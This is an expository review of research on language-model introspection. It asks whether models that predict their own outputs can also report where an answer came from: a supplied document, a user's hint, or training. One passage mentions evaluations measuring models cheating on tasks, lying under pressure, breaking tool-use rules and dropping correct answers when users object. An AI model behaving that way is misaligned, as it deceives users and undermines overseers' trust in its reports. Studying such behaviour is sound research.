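# Whether language models that can predict their own behavior can also report where their knowledge came from

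## The two abilities and the question that connects them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People increasingly ask these models about themselves, including how they would behave in some situation, how sure they are of a claim, and what they based an answer on. A fluent answer may carry no information about the model, and researchers have begun to test when it does. In some experiments, they ask a model to predict its output on a prompt it has not answered. In others, they ask it where an answer or a piece of knowledge came from. Because both abilities look like self-knowledge, it is easy to overlook the open question of whether being able to predict its own behavior also enables a model to report where its knowledge came from.

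Suppose we give a model a one-sentence document, "The capital of France is Paris," and ask for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris." We could then ask it to predict what the second character of its completion would be if we asked it to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the". We could also ask whether its answer "Paris" came from the document or from what it had learned in training.

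The reply to the question about 1931 is a self-prediction, a statement about what the model would output on a given prompt, made without producing that output first. The prompt comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They ask for a property of the output, such as its second character, because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and simply complete the sentence. They also bar the model from writing out intermediate reasoning. The experimenter can easily check the prediction by giving the same model the bare prompt in a separate conversation. In their example, the completion is "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct prediction is "i".

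The reply to the question about Paris is a source report, a claim about how the answer came about. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) use the Paris document and also an irrelevant one, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." The model answers "Paris" in both cases, so the answer alone doesn't show where it came from. Checking whether the document supports the answer doesn't show this either, because a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France supports "Paris" whether or not the model used it.

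### What a model has learned and what it has in front of it

Language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples; a developer might use it to adapt a general model to radiological images. Researchers who study self-reports fine-tune a model on questions about itself to see whether it can learn to answer them, or plant facts in it at a known time so that they can later compare its report with a history they control.

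The context is the text the model can read when it answers, including instructions, documents, results from tools such as a search engine, and earlier turns of the conversation. Much of it may come from neither the user nor the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software fetches pages from the web or a company's database and adds them to the context before the model replies.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights without finding it in the context. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of how models write code when a document contradicts what they learned, makes this measurable. It splits a prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*, and treats the model's response to *q* alone, which can be written M(*q*), as its parametric knowledge on *q*. In the France example, M(*q*) is "Paris", and so is M(*c*, *q*), the response to the document and question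 together. If the document instead names Tokyo as the capital and the model answers "Tokyo", the two responses differ, and the answer clearly came from the document, since the model does not give it without the document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls such a clash a context-memory conflict. It distinguishes this from intra-memory conflict, in which the training data contradict each other, as they do about facts that change with time. A source report would be most useful when context and weights agree, because when they disagree the answer already shows where it came from.

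A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next in ordinary use, but its activations, the numbers its units compute while processing a text, vary with the text. To find out what information activations carry, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model's history. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of facts about people, one set after another. They replaced every person's name with an invented one so that nothing from pre-training could help. They then trained a probe to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last, and it was right about 90 percent of the time on names left out of the probe's training.

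The activations of that model therefore differed according to when it had learned about a name. But a probe finds correlations, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information in later computation, so the information may never affect the output. A successful probe shows at most that the activations contain information a source report could draw on. A separate test is needed to show whether the model can put that information into words.

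### Four questions about origin

"Where did that come from?" can mean several things, and experimenters have studied at least four of them.

Researchers can ask a model whether an answer came from a document in the context or from training, as in the Paris question. The possible replies are "context" for the document and "knowledge" for training.

One form of the question is whether a supplied hint changed the answer. For example, a user may write that the answer is probably X, and the model may answer X when it might have done so anyway. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test for this by deleting the suggestion, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged and having the model answer again several times. If the model gives the suggested answer with the suggestion but rarely without it, the suggestion had influence. The same procedure works for a retrieved passage,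 a tool's output or another AI system's answer.

Whether an answer depends on a document and whether the model used the document to produce it are separate questions, as the Paris example shows. If the document is removed, the model still answers "Paris," so by the removal test the document had no influence, and a report crediting it would count as an error. Yet the model may well have copied the word from the document when it was there, in which case a reply of "context" would be correct. Zhou and colleagues note that their definition measures dependence and doesn't cover internal reliance. Because the same report can be right under one definition and wrong under the other, an accuracy score means little unless the reader knows which one the experimenters used.

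The question can also be whether the model or someone else wrote a given statement. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tests this with pairs of words. In some trials, the user supplies both words and the model repeats the second. In others, the user supplies only the first word and the model generates the second. Afterwards, the model has to identify which of the second words it generated. A model that confuses its own statements with the user's may treat its earlier mistake as a fact the user provided and build on it for the rest of the conversation.

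Psychologists studied this ability in people long before anyone tested it in machines. They use "reality monitoring" to mean telling what one perceived from what one imagined, and "source monitoring" to mean judging where a memory came from more generally. On the source-monitoring account, people usually judge a memory's origin from what the memory is like as they recall it, rather than by retrieving a label attached to it. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, applied the idea to language models by giving Mistral-7B, a small open model, a word-recall test from 1975. In many of its failures, the model produced a word that was not on the list but was strongly associated with the cue, as if associations from training had overridden the list in the conversation. Chauvet suggested that such models keep poor track of where information came from. This was a conjecture about source reports, since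 the test had only sixteen target words and never asked the model for a source.

Finally, one can ask when in training, or from what training data, a model learned a fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked their model which training stage an invented name, such as "prickly cyan mouse", belonged to. A chatbot user might want to know something similar, such as whether a statement about a country's government rests on old or recent text. Here the source text is not in the context, so any remaining information about where the fact came from has to be in the weights. Outsiders can seldom check the model's answer, since few developers publish their training data in full, so the experiments use models whose training history the researchers made themselves.

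### Why anyone would ask the model

A reader has reason to weigh an answer by where it came from. Suppose a search tool returns a page containing claim X, and the model then answers X. If the model would have given that answer without the page, both the page and the model's training support X, although the two may share an earlier source. If the model answers X only because of the page, its answer adds no evidence, since it would have repeated a false claim just as readily. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about users' suggestions, arguing that a model's agreement corroborates the user only if the model would have given that answer anyway. The reader needs to know whether the answer depends on the page, but can see only that the two match.

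Other ways to find out take more work than asking the model. The removal test requires new answers for each piece of text being tested. Zhou and colleagues generate four per piece, so a conversation with twenty documents would need eighty extra answers. Probes need the model's activations, which a person can record only with access to the weights, and many developers offer their models only through an online service. Asking takes one more line of text. Binder and colleagues count this among the advantages of models that can report on themselves, since one could "simply ask" a model about its beliefs and goals instead of laboriously analyzing its internals.

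Asking a model where its knowledge came from takes little effort, but the reply is useful only if it is right often enough. A false report can do more harm than no report, because a reader may count an answer the model took from another source as an independent second opinion. A model can also give a correct report without any special access to its own workings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates such access with hunger. A person feels their own hunger, while others have to infer it from a facial expression, a remark or a physiological measurement. Philosophers call the person's advantage privileged access. For language models, the term covers information about itself that a model can use but an outside model with the same evidence cannot.

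The same paper describes a case in which the advantage was missing. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, after writing a sentence. But the model tended to report a low temperature whenever the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence, and a different model shown the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well. Source reports raise the same doubt about whether a model is drawing on its own internal state. A model that answers "context" whenever a relevant document is in view will often be right, but anyone else who can see the document could do as well by following the same rule.

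A stricter standard, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Song and colleagues, requires a model to obtain information about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than a third party's observation of those states, or that uses less computation. This standard suits the practical question because there is little reason to ask a model where its answer came from if an outside model can judge that equally well from the conversation alone, without using more computation.

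### The possible answers

Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behavior better than other models trained on the same examples of that behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broader survey, calls the results on privileged access mixed. If the advantage is real, it could be relevant to models' reports of where their knowledge came from in three ways.

A single ability might cover both tasks. The model would have some general access to its own workings and use it both to predict its outputs and to report what they were based on. We would then expect training in self-prediction to improve source reports without separate training on them, and models that are good at one task to be good at the other.

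Self-prediction might instead help a model report only some kinds of origin. The question about hints is the obvious candidate, since it depends on what the model would have answered under a different prompt. Questions about authorship or the time of learning don't depend on this. If so, better self-prediction would improve answers to some of the four questions more than others.

Alternatively, the two abilities might be separate. A model could report where its knowledge came from using a different mechanism, or only by reading the visible conversation, and it could then have either ability without the other.

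These answers may not generalize beyond the models tested. Binder and colleagues worked with GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models available in 2024, Afendulev and colleagues with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues mainly with one of about a billion parameters. The strongest current systems are much more capable than any of these. A large model may have an ability that a small one lacks, and two abilities that are linked in one model may not be linked in another.

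## What the self-prediction experiments show

A correct self-prediction is not by itself evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider might have made the same prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore define introspection by comparing two models. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked and a stronger model M2, given the same question and M1's training data, does not.

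The paper's examples show which reports its definition of introspection excludes. A model may report that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, but many other models can work that out. A model that identifies itself as GPT-4o from OpenAI is probably repeating its training data or its instructions. The claim "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could be introspective if the model's training included no corrections of its multiplication. If there were many corrections, another model could draw the same conclusion from them. The definition rules out certain sources for the fact but doesn't specify how the model must get it.

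### The cross-prediction test

Binder and colleagues apply the definition by training two models, M1 and M2, to predict M1's behavior. They record the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to thousands of ordinary prompts and extract a property from each answer, such as its second character. They then fine-tune Llama on about 30,000 questions of the form "Suppose you were asked the following", with the correct property as the target reply. The resulting model is M1. To create M2, they fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions, with M1's behavior as the correct answer. Finally, both models answer new questions about what M1 would output.

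People often say the two models had "the same data", meaning the same kind and number of examples of M1's behavior rather than the same pre-training text. GPT-4o never went through the pre-training that produced Llama, so the experiment doesn't meet the second part of the definition as written. Binder and colleagues assume that examples of M1's behavior are roughly as useful for this task as M1's whole training data would be. They do give M2 one small advantage. Fine-tuning slightly changes how Llama answers, and M2 learns from Llama's answers after that change, which are the ones M2 has to predict.

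The properties are simple. They include the first, second or third character or word of the output, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether the answer belongs to a given set of options, and whether a choice fits a description such as "wealth-seeking". The training questions come from six tasks, including completing sentences from Wikipedia and continuing lists of countries. Six other tasks are used only for testing, including continuing lists of animals and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Both groups use the same properties, so the test covers new tasks but no new kinds of question. For example, a model that has learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions must do the same for its continuations of animal lists. The ban on step-by-step reasoning applies throughout.

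The answers to some of these questions are easy to guess. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80 percent of the time, a predictor that always replies "even" will be right 80 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues count self-prediction as a failure unless it is more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

### What the test found

Before training, the models did about as well as that strategy. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the held-out tasks from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. Some of this gain may have come from learning to reply at all, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as an error. Comparing two trained models avoids this problem, because they rarely refuse.

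| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did. GPT-4o is generally the more capable of the two and predicted its own behavior well, so its weaker predictions of Llama are unlikely to mean that it was simply bad at the task. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

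More training examples would probably not have closed the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama and Llama's accuracy at predicting itself. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training, GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 samples. Llama's accuracy was 48.5 percent, so it was still wrong about itself roughly half the time.

The models' predictions also roughly matched how often they gave each answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. A well-calibrated model asked for the second character of its answer would then say "a" 70 percent of the time. Binder and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on the animal task. Training in self-prediction reduced the gap from 23.0 to 8.7, while training another model on the same behavior reduced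 it only to 21.3. The training samples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about how often the model would give its second or third choice.

In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the new samples involved self-prediction. The fine-tuning changed many of GPT-4o's answers, including answers to prompts outside the new training set. If GPT-4o had merely memorized a description of itself, its predictions should have kept matching its old behavior. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

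Binder and colleagues also considered explanations that don't involve introspection. The self-trained model might have learned a simple rule, such as repeating the last item of a list, but a capable outside model should have learned that rule too. Self-prediction training might also make a model's behavior more uniform and so easier to predict. But when they selected prompts on which the behavior of the trained and untrained models was about equally varied, the self-trained model kept its advantage.

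### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulating itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run of computation through the network's layers. In their example, the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount", which the model would continue with "Fuji". If the model is asked for the second character of its continuation, it might arrive at "Fuji" in its middle layers and at "u" in later ones, then output "u" without having written "Fuji".

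On this account, the computation that normally produces the answer also produces the prediction. This would explain why an outside model trained on thousands of examples of another model's behavior still predicts it less accurately than that model predicts itself. If GPT-4o predicts Llama by simulating a continuation, it gets its own continuation and has to correct for the differences between the two models. The account would also explain why a model's predictions change along with its behavior, since fine-tuning that alters the answer also alters the simulation.

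The failures also fit the simulation explanation. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the sentiment of a movie review or the length of a response. Each of these depends on many tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it. A model can't write a story within the single forward pass that produces the first token of its prediction. The trained GPT-4o couldn't predict even the third word of its output, as one would expect if the simulation reaches only a token or so ahead.

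Self-simulation is still a conjecture. The models' failures to predict long outputs are compatible with it but don't show that it occurs, because long outputs may be hard to predict by any method. Binder and colleagues studied only the models' outputs and left to later work the search for the simulated answer in the activations of an open model such as Llama.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

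GPT-4o may be a poor choice of outsider because it differs from Llama in training text, design and behavior, any of which could make Llama hard for it to predict. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test needs an outsider that closely resembles the model it is predicting. If a near-copy of Llama could predict Llama just as well as Llama does, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would reflect the differences between the two models rather than any special access Llama has to itself.

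A test of this idea used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters (roughly, adjustable weights) and gave them no extra training. The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

For each pair, they first read off the probability the model assigns to each sentence. The difference between the two log probabilities is the model's direct preference:

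direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues then ask the model in words, for example, which of two sentences is better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies. They measure the model's stated preference as the difference between the log probabilities of the two replies. They average this over both orders of the sentences, because models sometimes favor whichever option comes first.

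The next test correlates model A's stated preferences with model B's direct preferences for every possible pair, including each model paired with itself. If A draws on its own probabilities when it answers, its stated preferences should fit its own direct preferences best. But they would also fit A's direct preferences better than an unrelated model's if A's answers merely reflected a general knowledge of English that models acquire in slightly different forms.

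To separate these possibilities, Song and colleagues measure the similarity of A and B by correlating their direct preferences, which requires no questions. They then use a regression, which estimates one factor's contribution while holding others fixed, to test for privileged access. If models have it, being the same model should add something beyond similarity.

Song and colleagues found no such boost. Both the models' probabilities and their replies usually favored the grammatical sentence, but the two measures were only weakly correlated. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25 on the 294 sentence pairs analyzed, which excluded those on which nearly all models agreed. One model's replies matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike. In a regression that accounted for this similarity, a model's replies matched its own probabilities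 slightly less well than predicted. An analysis of only the largest models gave the same result.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continues a text. The texts were Wikipedia passages, recent news articles, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no correct continuation, so models can't agree just because they all know the right answer. Here too, a model's replies showed no special connection to its own probabilities.

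This is strong evidence that models don't automatically consult their own probabilities when they answer questions about language. It is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues' findings, because the models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training. The questions were also about English, not the model. A model asked which sentence is better may well try to give the correct answer, even if it would tend to write something different. Song and colleagues mention the fine-tuning and the missing control for similarity as possible reasons for the different results.

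The objection about similarity remains, because Binder and colleagues did not train a near-copy of Llama to predict Llama. Their behavior-change experiment comes closest. It used two versions of GPT-4o that differed by only 1,000 samples of fine-tuning, and the later version predicted its own behavior better than its predecessor's. But the later version made all the predictions, so the experiment did not test whether a second, almost identical model could have predicted the new behavior equally well.

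If a near-copy succeeded in predicting Llama's answers, it might do so by simulating its own answers, which would usually be the same as Llama's. Its success would show that Llama's access to the information is not exclusive, but Llama might still be predicting itself by simulation.

### Cases where models disagree

Another way to deal with similarity is to look only at questions on which two models behave differently. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this for a related prediction, whether a model will answer a question correctly. They trained probes to predict this from activations at the end of the question, before any answer, rather than asking the models. One probe received the target model's own activations, and others received the activations of a different model that had read the same question. If a model's internal state contains private information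 about whether it will answer correctly, the probe on its own activations should do better.

On the full set of questions, probes on a model's own activations usually predicted its success no better than probes on another model's activations. The main comparison covered Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the factual questions, the two kinds of probe did about equally well for Qwen and Llama. Probes on Gemma's own activations did predict its success better, but Gemma's activations were also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so this could just mean that Gemma represents questions better.

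Ashuach and colleagues found that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. Activations in Llama that predict its own success therefore also predict Qwen's most of the time, even if they contain no information about Qwen. To remove this overlap, they used the same probes, trained on all the questions, but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

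On the factual questions, the probe on the model's own activations now did better than the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was small, about 5 percent of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers of the network and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it reflects the model's attempt to retrieve a particular fact. There was no advantage on the mathematics problems. When the larger Qwen 3 32B was added, its own probe had a significant advantage on two of the three factual sets and none in mathematics.

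The selection of questions may exaggerate the size of the factual advantage. On these questions, the target model fails whenever the outside model succeeds, so an outside probe that has learned to rely on signs of the outside model's success will predict wrongly. Part of the gap may therefore come from the outside probe's errors and not from extra information available to the inside probe. But the outside probe could hardly make these errors unless activations contain something specific to the model they come from.

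The study supports a modest version of Binder and colleagues' claim for facts that a model retrieves from its weights, and it shows that averaging over all questions can hide such information. But it concerns what a probe can find in the activations, and a model may be unable to report that information.

### Predicting tendencies

People who ask a model about itself often want to know how it tends to behave, not just what character or word it will produce next. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of these tendencies on nine evaluations, including cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each subject of an exam. The model estimates these rates, and the researchers correlate its estimates with the measured rates. A correlation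 of 1 would mean that the estimates rise and fall exactly with the behavior, and 0 that they are unrelated to it.

When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behavior was 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, estimated it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject. Showing the models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the researchers showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than themselves, the answers predicted each model's behavior at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

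Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers about itself with the behavior of every model in the study. The answers correlated with the model's own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. If the answers rested on self-knowledge, the first correlation should be clearly higher. Similar behavior across the models can't explain the small gap. Largely the same exam subjects were difficult for all the models, but on the evaluations of rule-breaking, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model.

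When the question asked about "you" instead of AI agents in general, models did give lower estimates on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not predict their own behavior detectably better than smaller models predicted theirs, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

These results limit what one can conclude from the cross-prediction test, but they don't contradict it. Binder and colleagues asked about the output on one given prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about a rate across many. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. Training on single prompts improved the models' predictions about single outputs but not about their general tendencies. Training on measured rates improved their direct estimates of such rates, but not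 the estimates they gave when shown the exact questions. Neither gain carried over broadly to other evaluations. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behavior, so a model could describe how it had behaved before the training.

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation fits well with self-simulation. When a model is about to answer a single prompt, the forward pass already contains at least part of the answer, and fine-tuning can teach the model to report some property of that answer. No single forward pass contains a rate across hundreds of conversations. The model would have to simulate all those conversations to find the rate, so it relies instead on what it has learned about AI systems in general. Fine-tuning on rates can then only teach it the figures, as it might teach any other fact.

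### Cues in the prompt

A model can also seem to be monitoring itself when it is only responding to its input text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined a 2025 experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of actions, some morally wrong and some innocent. They labeled each description according to the model's activations while it processed the text. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions, which looked like evidence that it had access to its activations.

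In one version of the experiment, the labels came from a probe trained to separate morally wrong actions from innocent ones, so a model could predict the labels by judging the actions, without any information about its activations. Singh and colleagues then trained a new probe on shuffled moral labels. This probe still computed its labels from the activations, but the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common label.

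Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a task that is closer to source reports. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) had used a model's activations to measure how strongly it favored a fact from its training over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues sorted these results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time about the strength of the fact from training. They also trained a simple classifier on only the network's initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and the false capital "Rome". The classifier received no indication that there was a conflict, yet it was right 57 percent of the time. They suggest it may have picked up on how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably.

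In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that Claude models could sometimes tell when he added the pattern for a concept to their activations. In another test, Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported interference with its "thoughts" in these trials too. When they asked it to choose among interference with its activations, manipulation of the text and neither, it performed near chance. It may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell whether the cause was in the prompt or in its activations.

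Such cues do not easily explain the results of Binder and colleagues, because both models in the cross-prediction test read the same question and learned from the same kind of examples. If the wording of the prompt revealed what Llama would say, GPT-4o could have used it too. Singh and colleagues accept that the models in that experiment show some privileged access, but they object to calling it introspection in a strong sense, which they think requires a separate process that monitors the model's other computations. A model that only runs its ordinary computation and reports a property of the result would not qualify. They also point out that training may have given the models a task-specific mechanism, so the result doesn't show that models have a general ability to examine themselves.

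### How far the advantage goes

Part of this disagreement is about whether to call self-simulation introspection. If self-simulation is the right account, Llama has a real advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama, whatever we call it. That advantage is privileged, in the sense used here, if no outside model with the same evidence could match it. Testing this would require an experiment that Binder and colleagues did not run, which is to train a near-copy of Llama on the same examples and see whether it predicts Llama as well as Llama does.

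The evidence so far suggests that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, after fine-tuning for the task, can predict simple properties of their own short outputs better than quite different models can. Binder and colleagues found no such advantage when the models had to predict whether a user's objection would change their answer, and the training did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

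## Does knowing what one would say imply knowing where it came from?

A model might predict its own outputs perfectly, including that it will answer "Paris" after reading a document about France. Whether it can also correctly report where "Paris" came from depends on what counts as a correct report, and there are at least three standards for that.

Under the dependence standard, a report that credits the document is correct if the answer would change without the document. An experimenter can check this with the removal test. Under the process standard, the report is correct if the computation that produced the answer used the document, for instance by copying "Paris" from it rather than recalling the word from the weights. Checking this requires examining or altering the model's activations. Under the history standard, which applies to reports about training, a model's report that it learned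 the fact from an encyclopedia is correct if training on the encyclopedia taught it the fact. Checking this requires a record of the training data and a way to tell which parts taught the model the fact.

### A rule for dependence

Zhou and colleagues give the dependence standard an exact form. In their removal test, each text points to a known answer, and the model answers the question once with the text and four times without it. Let *c* be the number of these four reruns that match the text's answer. The text is

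- influential if the original answer matches the text's answer and *c* is 0 or 1;
- non-influential if the original answer does not match the text's answer, or if *c* is 3 or 4;
- unscored if the original answer matches and *c* is 2.

A correct source report credits a text if it was influential and doesn't credit it if it was non-influential.

Two cases from their data show how the rule works. Both involve a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. In the first, the model was asked which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas*, and the user suggested J.R. Ewing. The model answered "J.R. Ewing", but in all four reruns without the suggestion it gave the right answer, "Bobby Ewing". So *c* is 0, and the suggestion counts as influential. In the second, the model was asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, and the user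 suggested 32. The model answered 32, both with the suggestion and in all four reruns without it. Here *c* is 4, so the suggestion counts as non-influential, and it would be incorrect to report the user as the source. Zhou and colleagues left out cases in which exactly two reruns gave the suggested answer, which made up 1 to 6 percent of users' suggestions, depending on the model and the set of questions.

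A single rerun could give a misleading label, because a model's word choice is partly random. Zhou and colleagues estimate from a simulation that four fresh reruns would leave 97 to 98 percent of the labels unchanged. The labels are fairly stable, but they don't always match what people mean when they say that an answer depended on a text.

In a single run, a model can rely on a text that it doesn't usually need. In one case that Zhou and colleagues examined, three of the four reruns gave the suggested answer, so the text counted as non-influential. But the model's written reasoning in the original run showed that it did not recognize the phrase "Quality Vandal" and relied on a search result instead.

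The label can also depend on which answers count as the same. One question was what "keep fallin' on my head" in a Burt Bacharach song, and the user suggested "raindrops". Without the suggestion, the model answered "raindrops" once and "rain" three times. The matching procedure treated "rain" as a different answer, so *c* was 1 and the suggestion was labeled influential. If it had treated "rain" as a match, *c* would have been 4 and the label would have been the opposite.

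Under the rule, a text that changes an answer without supplying it doesn't count as influential. For example, a false suggestion might lead a model to avoid a mistake it would otherwise have made. The answer would then depend on the suggestion in the ordinary sense, but the suggestion wouldn't count as influential because the answer doesn't match it.

A harder problem arises when two texts agree. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer and reads two web pages that both give it. If we remove either page, the model still gets the answer from the other. Each page therefore gets a *c* of 4, and the rule would count "none" as a correct report even though the answer came entirely from the pages. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when texts matter only jointly, an experimenter would have to remove them together.

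### Where the standards conflict

The dependence and process standards can require different reports even with a single document, as the Paris example showed. Afendulev and colleagues use only facts that the model gets right when an uninformative sentence replaces the document, and they generate answers without randomness. All four reruns without the true document should therefore also produce "Paris", so the influence rule requires the report "none", but Afendulev and colleagues treat "context" as the expected report.

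| Document | Model's answer | Correct report under the influence rule | Report that Afendulev and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | none | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | the document | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | none | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | none | knowledge |

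"None" and "knowledge" amount to the same claim here, so the two approaches disagree only about the true document.

"Context" would be correct under the process standard if the model took the word from the document. That is plausible because the model was instructed to use a relevant document and otherwise answer from its own knowledge, but the experiments do not establish that it followed these instructions in each case. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the internal state behind a report reflects that the document contained the answer, that the model used it, or both. A network might also produce a word by copying and recalling at the same time, in which case neither "context" nor "knowledge" would fully describe the process.

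The better standard depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants a second opinion on a document needs to know whether the model would have agreed with it without seeing it. But a hospital that has told a model to answer from its current guidelines needs to know whether the model is using them, even if they match what it learned in training, because next year's guidelines may not match.

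The history standard has a similar ambiguity. Removing one encyclopedia article from the training data would probably not change the answer "Paris", because many other texts contain the same fact. By this measure, no single article would be influential, though the model may have learned something from all of them. A model's reports about its training are easier to judge when a fact appears in only one place, as it does when researchers invent it and add it to the training data once.

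### The argument from self-prediction to source reports

The best case for a connection between the two abilities uses the dependence standard:

1. A model can predict what it would answer if the prompt were different.
2. Whether an answer depends on a text is a fact about what the model would answer if the prompt lacked that text.
3. Therefore, a model can report whether its answer depends on a text.

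In the *Dallas* example, the model would predict that it answers "Bobby Ewing" to the question alone. Since it answered "J.R. Ewing", it would attribute that answer to the user.

If we define dependence by the influence rule, the second premise is true almost by definition. The main gap is that the rule uses four reruns, while a prediction would normally concern one. Zhou and colleagues report that this makes little difference in practice. They measure agreement by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of influential and non-influential texts that a method identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. A single rerun reproduced the four-rerun labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this is somewhat optimistic because the single rerun was one of the four. A model that could reliably predict one answer to the bare question would therefore have nearly all the information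 it needs to identify influential texts.

The first premise is less secure, since even the models that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned were wrong about half the time on simple properties of their own outputs. A source report is less demanding than those tests in one respect, because the model only has to predict whether it would give the suggested answer without the text, not which answer it would give. If it wrongly predicts "Cliff Barnes", another character in *Dallas*, it will still conclude correctly that "J.R. Ewing" came from the user. But when the text made no difference, a wrong prediction makes the source report wrong too. A model that would have answered 32 anyway but predicts 28 will wrongly attribute the answer to the user.

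A source report is harder in another respect. The tests by Binder and colleagues had no suggested answer in the context. After a user suggests 32 houses, the model has to predict what it would have said without reading "32", while "32" is still in its context and affecting its activations. If models predict themselves by simulating their own continuation, the suggestion is part of that simulation too, so the model may predict 32 whether or not it would have given that answer on its own.

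Of those tests, the one on users' objections is most like a source report, because the model had to compare its behavior with and without a piece of text. Self-prediction had no advantage on that test, so the evidence for the first premise comes from tasks that differ from the one in the argument.

### Whether a model uses the prediction

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a model asked about its sources will make the relevant prediction and base its report on it. The model might instead do something simpler, such as crediting the user whenever its answer agrees with the user's suggestion.

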